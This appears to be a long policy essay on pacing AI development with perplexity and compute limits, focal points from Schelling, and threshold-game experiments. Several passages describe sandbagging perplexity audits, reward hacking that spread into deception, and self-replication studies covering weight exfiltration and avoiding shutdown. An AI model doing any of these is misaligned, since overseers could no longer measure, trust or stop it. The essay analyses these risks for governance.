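A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit could have missed most of the progress in AI over that period.

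Pachocki knows about this gap, and his proposal mentions "other measurements". Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results, including results it gets by cheating. Anthropic's researchers found in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive in other situations. A perplexity limit could therefore make companies' AI somewhat less capable but harder to trust.

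Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much the limit would slow AI down, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

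If the same were true of the leading companies, a capability that is a year away would take about 1.9 years to arrive under a limit set at today's perplexity (1.3 to 2.9 years across the interval). That delay is considerable compared with the few months that Lifland expected from Amodei's waiting periods, but the limit would not prevent the capability, because models would keep getting more capable while staying within it.

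Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, particularly if a limit left later training as their only way to improve. They would probably then work harder on it, so he says a limit would at most halve the pace. His sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the effect of inventing them. Between GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose by 22 points in about 11 months with no change in loss. Another invention like that would make a perplexity limit much less effective.

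The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. Developers of open models often train them on answers from stronger closed models, so some of the improvement at fixed perplexity may come from improvements in the closed models. If the limit held those models back, this source of progress would shrink. Ivanov got similar results from code and web pages, which partly answers Ord's worry about testing on code, at least for open models.

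*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) raises the more pessimistic possibility that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those models could then probably build something smarter despite the limit.

### Comparing and checking the scores

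Rival companies also can't directly compare their perplexity scores if they divide text into tokens differently. When a long word is split into several tokens, each token is easier to predict on average than the whole word, so a company that uses shorter tokens gets a lower perplexity. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

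Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, since companies can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim objects that OpenAI's rivals shouldn't have to argue for the correction to get a fair rule.

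The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their models on their own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so Kaplan says the two companies' scales aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily create a shared test that solves this. Companies would also have reason to keep such a test out of their training data. They normally benefit when test questions leak into that data because their models score better, but under a perplexity limit a better score brings a company closer to having to stop.

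Companies would also have a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would spot that immediately, but a subtler trick might only need to affect one token in 200. If the model gave those tokens a probability 160,000 times too low, its loss would rise by 0.06, because the logarithm of 160,000 is about 12 and a two-hundredth of 12 is 0.06. A model at the edge of Pachocki's window would then appear to be at 0.76, even though its other predictions were as good as before.

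To catch tricks like this, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data. They might also train the model a little further to see whether its perplexity dropped suddenly. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice blatant cheating, but it would sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it divides text into tokens, and either could affect perplexity. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

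*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused methods would accumulate. If the limit were later relaxed, a company broke it, or a rival stole the methods, AI could quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They add that almost every way of slowing AI down has this problem in some form. A limit on compute does, unless it comes with restrictions on research like those in MIRI's treaty.

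Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party decides who has complied. They think even an incomplete standard could give companies something to improve on, and they would like the limit much more if it also covered research into better pretraining. They prefer other ways of slowing down, such as the cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean proposed.

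One proxy could fill some of the gaps in the other. MIRI's treaty already has a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. Companies that adopted a perplexity limit could add a similar ceiling on reinforcement learning, which would make it harder to switch to the path Kaplan fears. That ceiling would also become less effective as reinforcement learning became more efficient, and nobody has measured the pace of those gains as carefully as for pretraining. Auditors would need access to both the chips and the training code. Kaplan's post discusses outside evaluators who work within AI companies, according to the Rupture Brief, but neither of OpenAI's essays proposes an auditor.

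## Whether an arbitrary line can hold

Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit training compute and on what to count, and inspectors can count it exactly. The rivals still have to choose a number. They are limiting compute only because nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, and for the same reason no particular number stands out.

Suppose the rivals believe that AI becomes dangerous somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ operations, and that the danger point is equally likely to lie in any of the four orders of magnitude in that range. A limit of 10²⁶ operations then has a 25% chance of permitting a dangerous model, and each tenfold increase in the limit adds 25 percentage points. The risk never jumps, so the right limit depends on how much risk the rivals will accept.

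It also depends on exactly what they believe. The last column of the table is for people who agree that the middle of the range is 10²⁷ but are sure that the danger lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸:

| Accepted risk | Limit if the danger lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ | Limit if it lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
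| 25% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

Both groups would choose the same limit if they accepted a 50% risk, but their limits would differ almost tenfold if they accepted only a 1% risk. Cautious people may therefore find it harder to agree on a limit than reckless people, because a cautious limit depends on how early the danger could come, which is probably what they know least about.

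### One more step

Choosing a limit is hard, and so is keeping to it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ and one company trains a model with 1% more compute than that. In the first version of the example, this adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, and few people would abandon a treaty over it. The same is true of each further 1% increase, but about 231 of them raise compute tenfold and add 25 points of risk.

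The paradox of the heap is a similar puzzle. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. The puzzle arises because "heap" is a vague word. AI, however, may have a real danger point, in which case one of the small steps is disastrous, but nobody can tell which one.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why this matters between rivals. Retreating past a recognised line does more damage by changing what the other side expects than through the concession itself. A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can retreat to 50% and hold there, but if he retreats to 49%, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Similarly, a retreating army can make a stand at a river because both sides recognise it as the place to stop, but if the army gives up the river,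 neither side can predict where it will stop.

Schelling concluded that when rivals can't negotiate properly, the terms they settle on "cannot simply be a matter of degree". One of his examples is poison gas, which the main powers fighting in Europe largely refrained from using against each other in the Second World War. "No gas" avoided the questions that a rule allowing some gas would have raised about how much, where and against whom.

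Rivals can also exploit a matter of degree by crossing a line in small steps. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, credits the technique to children. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which he doesn't count as being "in" the water. He then stands up, with no more of him wet than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, reasoning that it averages out, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

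A company could gradually stretch a compute limit. It might leave failed training runs out of its total, then leave out the compute it used to generate training data, and then argue that a run slightly above the limit is balanced by another slightly below. RAND researchers describe how Russia, China and Iran did this with much higher stakes, using measures short of war to stretch the thresholds at which the United States would fight.

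### Arbitrary limits that work

Yet people live with arbitrary limits all the time. A car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 71 miles an hour, and nobody gains the judgement to vote the day they turn eighteen. Lawmakers could have chosen slightly different numbers, and in some countries they did. The limits still work reasonably well because having some limit usually matters more than having the best one.

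Engineers set arbitrary limits even for catastrophes. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million hours, attributed about a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, and divided the result among a hundred possible catastrophic failures. They admitted that the hundred was arbitrary, and assuming fifty would have doubled the probability allowed for each failure.

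Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has defended the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines against its critics, thinks AI should have limits even if their exact position is arbitrary. His example is a rule that a nuclear power station or an aircraft may have at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. He wouldn't mind adding or removing a zero, as long as there was a threshold. He accepts that AI may reach superintelligence gradually, without passing any obvious landmark, but he sees that as a reason to draw a line, since otherwise nobody would ever have an occasion to object. A technical body could then work out the details and revise them as the science improved.

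The argument shows that an arbitrary line can be useful, but all of these examples have an enforcer. An airline can't legally fly passengers in an aircraft that regulators haven't certified, and it doesn't need to guess which safety standard its competitors are following. An enforcer can also keep a line from moving too far. British police guidance has generally suggested penalties only from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, so many drivers treat 79 as the real limit on a 70 mph motorway. The effective limit doesn't rise much further, because drivers start getting fined at that point.

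Aviation regulators also have evidence that AI regulators lack, because they can test how often a pump fails and count crashes. Nobody can calculate the chance that people will lose control of a particular AI model, so regulators would have to translate "one in 10,000" into a limit on something measurable, such as compute. Well-informed people could disagree widely about where to set that limit, just as the two groups in the table differed almost tenfold over a 1% risk. A limit on superintelligence might also fail permanently the first time somebody broke it, while traffic laws still work despite millions of breaches a day.

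### Whether an agreement can make a number stand out

Schelling's objection is mainly about rivals who have to guess each other's intentions. In extracts from *Arms and Influence*, collected in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he concedes that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. AI companies can talk to each other, and so can governments. If they sign an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶, the agreement itself sets that number apart from the alternatives.

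A number may stand out even without a signature. In one of Schelling's games, two players win prizes only if they choose the same letter, and one of them has already proposed R. Both might come to regret the proposal, but they will still choose R, because neither can answer "If not R, what then?" To some extent, people settle on round numbers in the same way. Schelling remarks that a car salesman whose lowest price is $2,507.63 is practically begging the customer to knock off the $7.63. When governments were deciding how to fund a relief agency in the 1940s, they considered many complicated formulas and settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. Precedent helps too, even when it has little logical relevance. A limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would have an advantage over 3.7 × 10²⁶, because the first two are round and already appear in law.

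But the letter R is easy to settle on because nobody has proposed another letter. By December 2026, the proposals for AI included 10²⁴ operations, a limit on perplexity, a 15% cap on research compute and a wait of 60 to 90 days. Schelling found that extra information can weaken a focal point. He asked people how two taxpayers should split a $25 bill if they had to agree without talking. When he told them only the two incomes, they split the bill in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people split it equally instead. Negotiators with many measures of AI to choose from might likewise settle on something simple, which could be no limit at all just as easily as an immediate stop.

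Even if a number stands out, rivals may not respect it. The 38th parallel in Korea followed no river or mountain range, yet Schelling thought it had helped the two sides settle into a stalemate. But North Korea had begun the war by crossing it, and a few months later American and South Korean forces crossed it northward. The parallel was a convenient place to stop once neither side could win, but it didn't stop an army that expected to win.

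A simple calculation shows what else is needed. Suppose that going slightly over the limit is worth g to a company, that the collapse of the agreement would cost it V, and that its rival will treat the overrun as a breach with probability q. Going over pays if

g > q · V

If g is 1 and V is 50, going over the limit is worthwhile whenever q, the chance of a response, is below 2%. When the limit is only a vague understanding, q is close to zero for a very small overrun, so the limit begins to erode. A signed limit raises q because any overrun, however harmless, now breaks a promise, and breaking a promise differs in kind from keeping it. This is the best reason to think that an agreement could make an arbitrary line hold. But it works only if both sides can measure precisely. If their estimates of compute could be wrong by 10%, an apparent overrun of 5% is weak evidence that anyone broke the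 agreement.

Rivals also need to believe that V is large. Schelling thought a limit gains authority when neither side is confident of finding another if it fails. After the first use of nuclear weapons in a war, for instance, it would be hard to say where either side would stop. A compute limit is weaker in this respect because another number is always nearby. A company that wants to train a bigger model can tell itself that if 10²⁶ fails, everyone will settle on 2 × 10²⁶.

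Schelling suggests a remedy for commitments with unclear edges: get a reputation for being unreasonable now and then. In the example, a rival that reacted to one small overrun in 25, chosen at random, would make such overruns unprofitable. But if reacting means ending the agreement, the rival would be giving up something it also values because of 0.1 percentage points of risk, and the company might well doubt that it would. A smaller penalty, such as letting the rival exceed the limit by the same amount, would be more believable, but it would move the line for both of them.

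### The self-replication "red line"

A difference in kind doesn't guarantee a clear line either. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help, seems like a natural place to draw one, since the system has either made a working copy or it hasn't. By 2024, several international statements on AI safety had listed it as a red line.

In December of that year, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI models had already crossed that line. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used freely downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba that were weaker than the best models of the time. They gave each model software that let it type commands into a computer, put its own files in the folder where it started, and told it to replicate itself on that machine. A trial succeeded if a separate,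 working copy was running at the end without human help. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's in five. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program running its own model after flagging it as a possible obstacle.

Google and OpenAI had tested their own models that year and reported that the models couldn't self-replicate. Pan and colleagues said they had mostly followed the companies' methods, though they prompted the models to plan three steps ahead. A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), repeated that AI had passed the red line. It said the results differed partly because earlier evaluations had tested separate skills, whereas the Fudan researchers had tested the task from start to finish.

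But the whole task was fairly easy. The system had its own files at hand and enough computing power for a second copy, and nobody was trying to stop it. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures skills a system would need without those advantages. It would have to get its model's files out of a secure computer, install them somewhere else, obtain money or computing power, and avoid being shut down. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true for only nine types. Every model failed a simulated identity check that required a forged document and a matching selfie. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were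 improving rapidly.

But these tests can't settle when a model has crossed the line. The institute says a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate in the real world, but passing all of them wouldn't guarantee that it could. In September 2025, *SOCK* (2025) introduced another benchmark, which grades replication and persistence on separate scales. The eight models it covered succeeded on 26 of 40 model-task combinations, and none got beyond level 2 on either scale. Because the benchmark treats replication as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, anyone who wants a red line has to choose a level.

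In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves on small devices, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). It added that "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) specified that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process. The Fudan models had more than twice as many parameters. So 22 months after researchers announced that AI had crossed the line, a leading company was warning that something very similar was about to happen:

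| Source | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Start a working copy of itself on a computer that already holds its files | Achieved in 5 and 9 of 10 trials |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Get its files out, install them, pay for computing power and avoid shutdown | Not yet, though models managed many of the parts |
| *SOCK*, September 2025 | Reach a level on two scales | Level 2 on both |
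| Anthropic, October 2026 | Copy itself on small devices, using a small model | Perhaps months away |

All four can be right because they are about different things. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat of self-replicating AI less novel than it seemed, and computer worms have indeed copied themselves across the internet since the 1980s. But a worm stops spreading when people fix the flaw it relies on, while a sufficiently capable AI could look for another.

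Pan and colleagues called for international cooperation to prevent uncontrolled replication, but no agreed response followed. Even if everyone had accepted the Fudan result, it wouldn't have been obvious what to do next. Companies and governments hadn't settled who would decide that a model had crossed the line or what anyone would do about it, and millions of developers were already using the two models by the time of the announcement.

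This is only weak evidence against lines that rivals have agreed on, since nobody had promised to stop at this one. But it counts against the idea that a line holds better just because it marks a difference in kind. "No gas" was simple partly because everyone knew what gas was. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would be far more arbitrary than a ban on self-replication, but it would have been easier to apply to the two models, because people could have argued only about what to count, not about what the limit meant.

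### Moving a line after crossing it

An AI company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz predicts that leading companies will follow their own judgement when it disagrees with a threshold. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects them to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects them to act as if it had crossed. He says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally.

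Anthropic's declaration in November fits the second half of the prediction fairly well, though the wording of its threshold already let it count progress that it only expected. The first half is harder to check from outside. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in July and may have done so for good reasons, to improve the definition, but people who see only the new wording can't tell whether it did.

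This flexibility may help a single company make better decisions than it would by following a rule to the letter, but it brings back the problem of the 49% for the company's rival. When the rival sees the company cross its own line and announce that this crossing didn't count, it can't know whether the next one will.

Redrawing a line can be dangerous even if everyone is honest. Suppose the rivals who think the danger lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ accept a 25% risk and set the limit at 10²⁶. If they reach it and nothing bad happens, they will believe the danger lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹, so a new limit of 5.6 × 10²⁶ again carries a 25% risk. If that goes well too, the same reasoning takes them to about 2 × 10²⁷. They never accepted more than a 25% risk at a time, but at the start, the chance that going this far would take them past the danger point was 58%. To keep the total risk at 25%, they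 would have had to stay at 10²⁶ however well things went.

The rivals in this example also assume they would notice if they passed the danger point. If people recognise the worst discontinuities only after crossing them, the fact that a crossing seems harmless is poor evidence that it was, and the rivals have even less reason to raise the limit.

Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, and to accept some real disadvantages for doing so. He expects people who are rushing to release a model to find excuses. He would still let companies change the rules, because they would never agree to a strict rule that they couldn't later relax. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a company is about to cross a threshold. Two rivals could write that into an agreement by allowing changes only on fixed dates and only with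 both sides' consent, so that neither could move a threshold to suit a model it had just trained.

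## What experiments on hidden thresholds show about cooperation

Researchers can't repeatedly bring AI companies to a real danger point to see which agreements hold, so the closest controlled evidence comes from research on climate change. Warming past some tipping point might cause an abrupt disaster, such as the loss of a large ice sheet, but scientists can't say exactly where that point is. Economists have turned this problem into games that students play for money. Players pay to hold back, everyone loses if the group holds back too little, and nobody learns how much was enough until it is too late to add more.

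### Why a hidden threshold weakens restraint

The theory behind these games comes from Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). In his model, each unit of restraint costs a player more than that player gains from it, although the other players benefit too. Everyone also suffers a loss if the group's total restraint falls short of a threshold.

If the players know the threshold, they can restrain themselves without an enforcer. Suppose the total will just reach the threshold if you do your share. Cutting your share by one unit saves you the cost of that unit but causes the whole loss X, so if X is large enough, neither you nor anyone else will do it. Doing nothing is also stable, because no player can reach the threshold alone. The players therefore only have to coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes, and a treaty can help them do that.

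Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. One more unit of restraint reduces the chance of disaster by only 1/W, so to each player it is worth X/W in avoided loss. If a unit costs c and directly returns b, a self-interested player supplies it only if

X/W > c − b

In the best-known experiments, X is €15, c is €1.00 and b is €0.05, so a unit has a net cost of €0.95. The player supplies it only if the width W is below about 15.8. A unit is worth €1.50 in avoided loss when W is 10, but only €0.15 when W is 100.

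Contributing the unit withheld at a width of 100 would have brought the group €2.00, twice its cost. Each of the ten players would have gained €0.15 in avoided loss and €0.05 directly. This makes the game a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by withholding but all of them do worse if everyone withholds.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. Players can use the average of the possible losses, and the drop at the threshold is as steep as when the loss is known. But even slight uncertainty about the threshold can make cooperation much harder. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries have to reach a threshold of 600 units, and they can sustain this by coordination if the loss is at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss has to be at least 8,703 before they can sustain an effort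 that is certain to be enough, although that effort is worthwhile for the group once the loss reaches 55.

### The first test

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1.00 each. Each chip contributed paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The group had only 100 cheap chips, so it needed to contribute at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss.

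Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither was binding. The instructions didn't mention the climate.

In other versions of the game, a computerised spinning wheel chose the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both, after everyone had contributed. Ten groups played each version:

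| What the players didn't know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In each of the two groups that missed the known threshold, a single player had contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was hidden, only 4 of the 20 groups contributed more than 100 chips and so had any chance of success. Their chances ranged from 7% to 20%, and all four failed.

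A hidden threshold tempts players to withhold contributions. If all ten players contribute everything, the group is certain to be safe, and each player ends up with €10 on top of a separate fund that covers any losses. A player who instead withholds the ten expensive chips saves €10, gives up €0.50 in direct returns, and accepts a 10% risk of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average. That leaves the player €8 better off on average. But if all ten do the same, the loss is certain and they all end up with nothing beyond the fund. When the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else contributes 15 chips, a player who withholds five expensive ones saves €5 but loses €15.25.

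Players also used communication differently when the threshold was hidden. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. With a hidden one, they proposed higher totals (166 chips on average, compared with 152) and pledged about 16 chips each, but contributed fewer than 8. Many said afterwards that they made their proposals to get others to contribute. In a prisoners' dilemma, a promise to hold back is therefore weak evidence that a player will do so, because a player who plans to break the promise also benefits from making it.

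### How narrow the range has to be

The theory predicts that cooperation will collapse at a particular width. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges to two versions of the earlier game, each centred on 150 chips:

| Where the threshold might be | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
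|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, which fits the predicted breakdown at 15.8. At a width of 10, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. At a width of 20, the best group contributed 139 chips, one too few to have any chance.

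The prediction was less accurate beyond the dividing line, where self-interested players should contribute nothing. Many contributed all their cheap chips, and some contributed more.

Somewhat better knowledge of a danger point may not produce enough restraint to avoid crossing it. Narrowing the range from 100 to 20 raised contributions by half, but the loss was still certain for every group. The dividing line of 15.8 depends on the size of the loss, and would double if the loss were €30 instead of €15.

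### Results that are less bleak

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) let players see how the others behaved and respond. Six players started with €40 each and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, they all lost 90% of what they had left. The threshold was €120 in one version and equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240 in another.

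In a third version, players didn't know how likely each value was. The experimenters had asked a student in another room to distribute 52 balls among the 13 possible values without knowing why, and they later drew one of those balls. This version is closest to the situation with AI, where there are no agreed odds for where the danger lies.

When groups knew the threshold, all ten reached it, contributing €121 on average. When they knew only the odds, they contributed €101 on average. When they didn't know the odds either, the average fell to €83, and group totals ranged from €26 to €118.

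The fall from €121 to €101 isn't necessarily a failure of cooperation. Complete safety wasn't worth buying, because it would have cost the players everything they had. Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that €100 was the best total for a group that wanted to maximise its expected earnings. In theory, purely self-interested players would have contributed at most €40 between them, much less than these groups did.

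Brown and Kroll (2017), in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, ran a similar game with 378 American students, who were also more cooperative than the theory predicts. Uncertainty lowered contributions, but they remained "surprisingly high" even where a purely self-interested player would have given about $6 out of $40. Giving some players $50 and others $30 didn't necessarily reduce contributions. However, the description of the uncertainty made a difference even when the payoffs were identical, so the size of the effect in any one experiment may depend partly on its wording.

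Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds, in which players couldn't communicate. Moderate increases in uncertainty usually had no clear effect on cooperation, and large ones usually reduced it. In one experiment, uncertainty increased contributions when the average threshold was low.

The experiments support the claim that a hidden threshold makes restraint harder, but not that it always eliminates restraint. The complete collapse occurred in a game that players played for real only once, and in which the first 100 chips contributed made them no safer. In the ten-round games, almost any contribution made them somewhat safer.

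### A warning halfway through

In these experiments the uncertainty stayed the same throughout, whereas people who expect warning signs think that rivals will learn more as they approach the danger. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university. They used the ten-round game, with a hidden threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay in a smaller range:

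| What the group knew | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after five rounds | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 after five rounds | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no measurable benefit, but the precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, so groups can recover from a slow start. The precise warning also seems to have made groups more likely to avoid the loss, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference from 42% could be due to chance.

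Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed near the middle of the range. If each player contributes $20, the group reaches $120 and has a 50% chance of losing 90% of what is left, so each player keeps $11 on average. If each contributes $22, they all keep $18 for certain. Contributing $2 more each would therefore have left players $7 better off on average, and they had a chance to agree on it just after the warning.

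Rivals who learned roughly where an AI danger point lies might make the same mistake and set their limit at the best estimate instead of the near edge of the range. The players also knew the warning was accurate and could act on it immediately, whereas AI companies would have to decide whether to believe a warning, perhaps after training the dangerous model.

### Whether an agreed target restores cooperation

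An upstream line is supposed to solve this problem by giving rivals a definite number to aim for while the real threshold stays hidden. Groups in several of these experiments could agree on such a number, but it didn't help much. In Dannenberg and colleagues' ten-round game, groups initially proposed about €123 on average whether or not they knew the threshold, but those that didn't even know the odds then contributed €40 less than that.

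Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, gave groups a more formal target. Groups of five had 100 chips between them, and the hidden threshold lay between 50 and 100. Each player proposed a target, and the median became the group's nonbinding target. On average, groups set a target of 84 chips, pledged 75 and contributed 58. That left an 84% chance of missing the threshold, in which case each player would lose €20.

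Social pressure helped only a little. In other versions, players graded one another on the scale used in German schools, either before contributing, halfway through or at the end. Grading tended to make targets and pledges more ambitious, but it had less effect on contributions. The most successful version, with grades at the end, raised contributions by 19% and reduced the risk to 62%, but this improvement was of borderline statistical significance.

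The theory explains why the target had so little effect: a group that misses it faces no extra penalty. Contributing 83 chips instead of 84 adds two percentage points to the group's risk, the same as contributing 69 instead of 70. Above 50 chips, an expensive chip costs its owner €1.00 and brings back only €0.40 in avoided loss and €0.05 in direct returns, whether or not the group has agreed on 84.

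In this game, a fine of slightly more than €0.55 for each expensive chip withheld would make contributing worthwhile once the group had passed 50. Barrett jokes that a Doomsday Machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe at a specified level of greenhouse gases, would solve the climate problem. His serious example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. The experiments are evidence against relying on an agreed target alone. None of them combined a hidden threshold with a penalty for missing the target, so they don't show that an enforced target would fail.

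Hurlstone and colleagues describe the nearest attempt, an earlier ten-round experiment in which players knew the final threshold and some groups also had to reach an intermediate one by the middle of the game. Contributions in these groups rose towards the intermediate threshold, dropped sharply and then rose again, and the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold. This gives some reason to think that a series of thresholds could help, but the experiment didn't test whether it would help when the final threshold is hidden.

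When the threshold was hidden in the game run by Dannenberg and colleagues, early contributions were a better sign of later cooperation than any target. Groups that contributed more in the first round tended to contribute much more later, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.78. The group that finished with €26 had started with €6, and the one that finished with €118 had started with €14. This doesn't prove that a good start causes later cooperation, since generous players would contribute more in every round. Still, a company that delays a training run probably gives its rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that only proposes a limit.

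### How far the results carry over to AI

The most obvious difference is the stakes. The students risked about €15, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. In the model, a larger loss makes restraint easier, and at a width of 100, a loss of more than €95 would make each expensive chip worth supplying. A company that took the danger seriously might therefore hold back even without knowing where the threshold is.

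However, in the climate games only the group's total matters, so one player can partly make up for another. With AI, a single company may be able to cross the danger point for everyone. If a company's rival is certain to cross it anyway, the company's own restraint won't prevent the loss, however large X is.

Cooperation may be easier among the leading AI companies or countries than in the experiments, which used groups of five to ten, because there might be fewer of them. In Barrett's treaty model, up to three countries can sustain full cooperation even without a catastrophic threshold, because if one leaves, the others cut back their own efforts so much that it gains nothing by leaving. This result depends on his assumptions about costs and benefits, but it suggests that two rivals may be more likely to cooperate than a group of ten.

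The games also didn't reward being first. A student who kept a chip instead of contributing it saved €1 but didn't take anything from the others. An AI company that exercises restraint may lose customers, investors and its lead. If each unit of restraint also gave a rival an advantage that cost the player €1, the net cost would rise from €0.95 to €1.95 and the dividing line would fall from 15.8 to 7.7. Even the range from 145 to 155, where groups mostly cooperated, would then be too wide.

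All the players in a group had the same information about the threshold and knew that it applied to everyone, but AI companies and governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and some doubt that there is a danger point. Someone who is sure there isn't one won't expect more restraint to prevent any loss. The experiments with unequal endowments don't test the effect of such disagreement, because rich and poor players can still agree about the danger.

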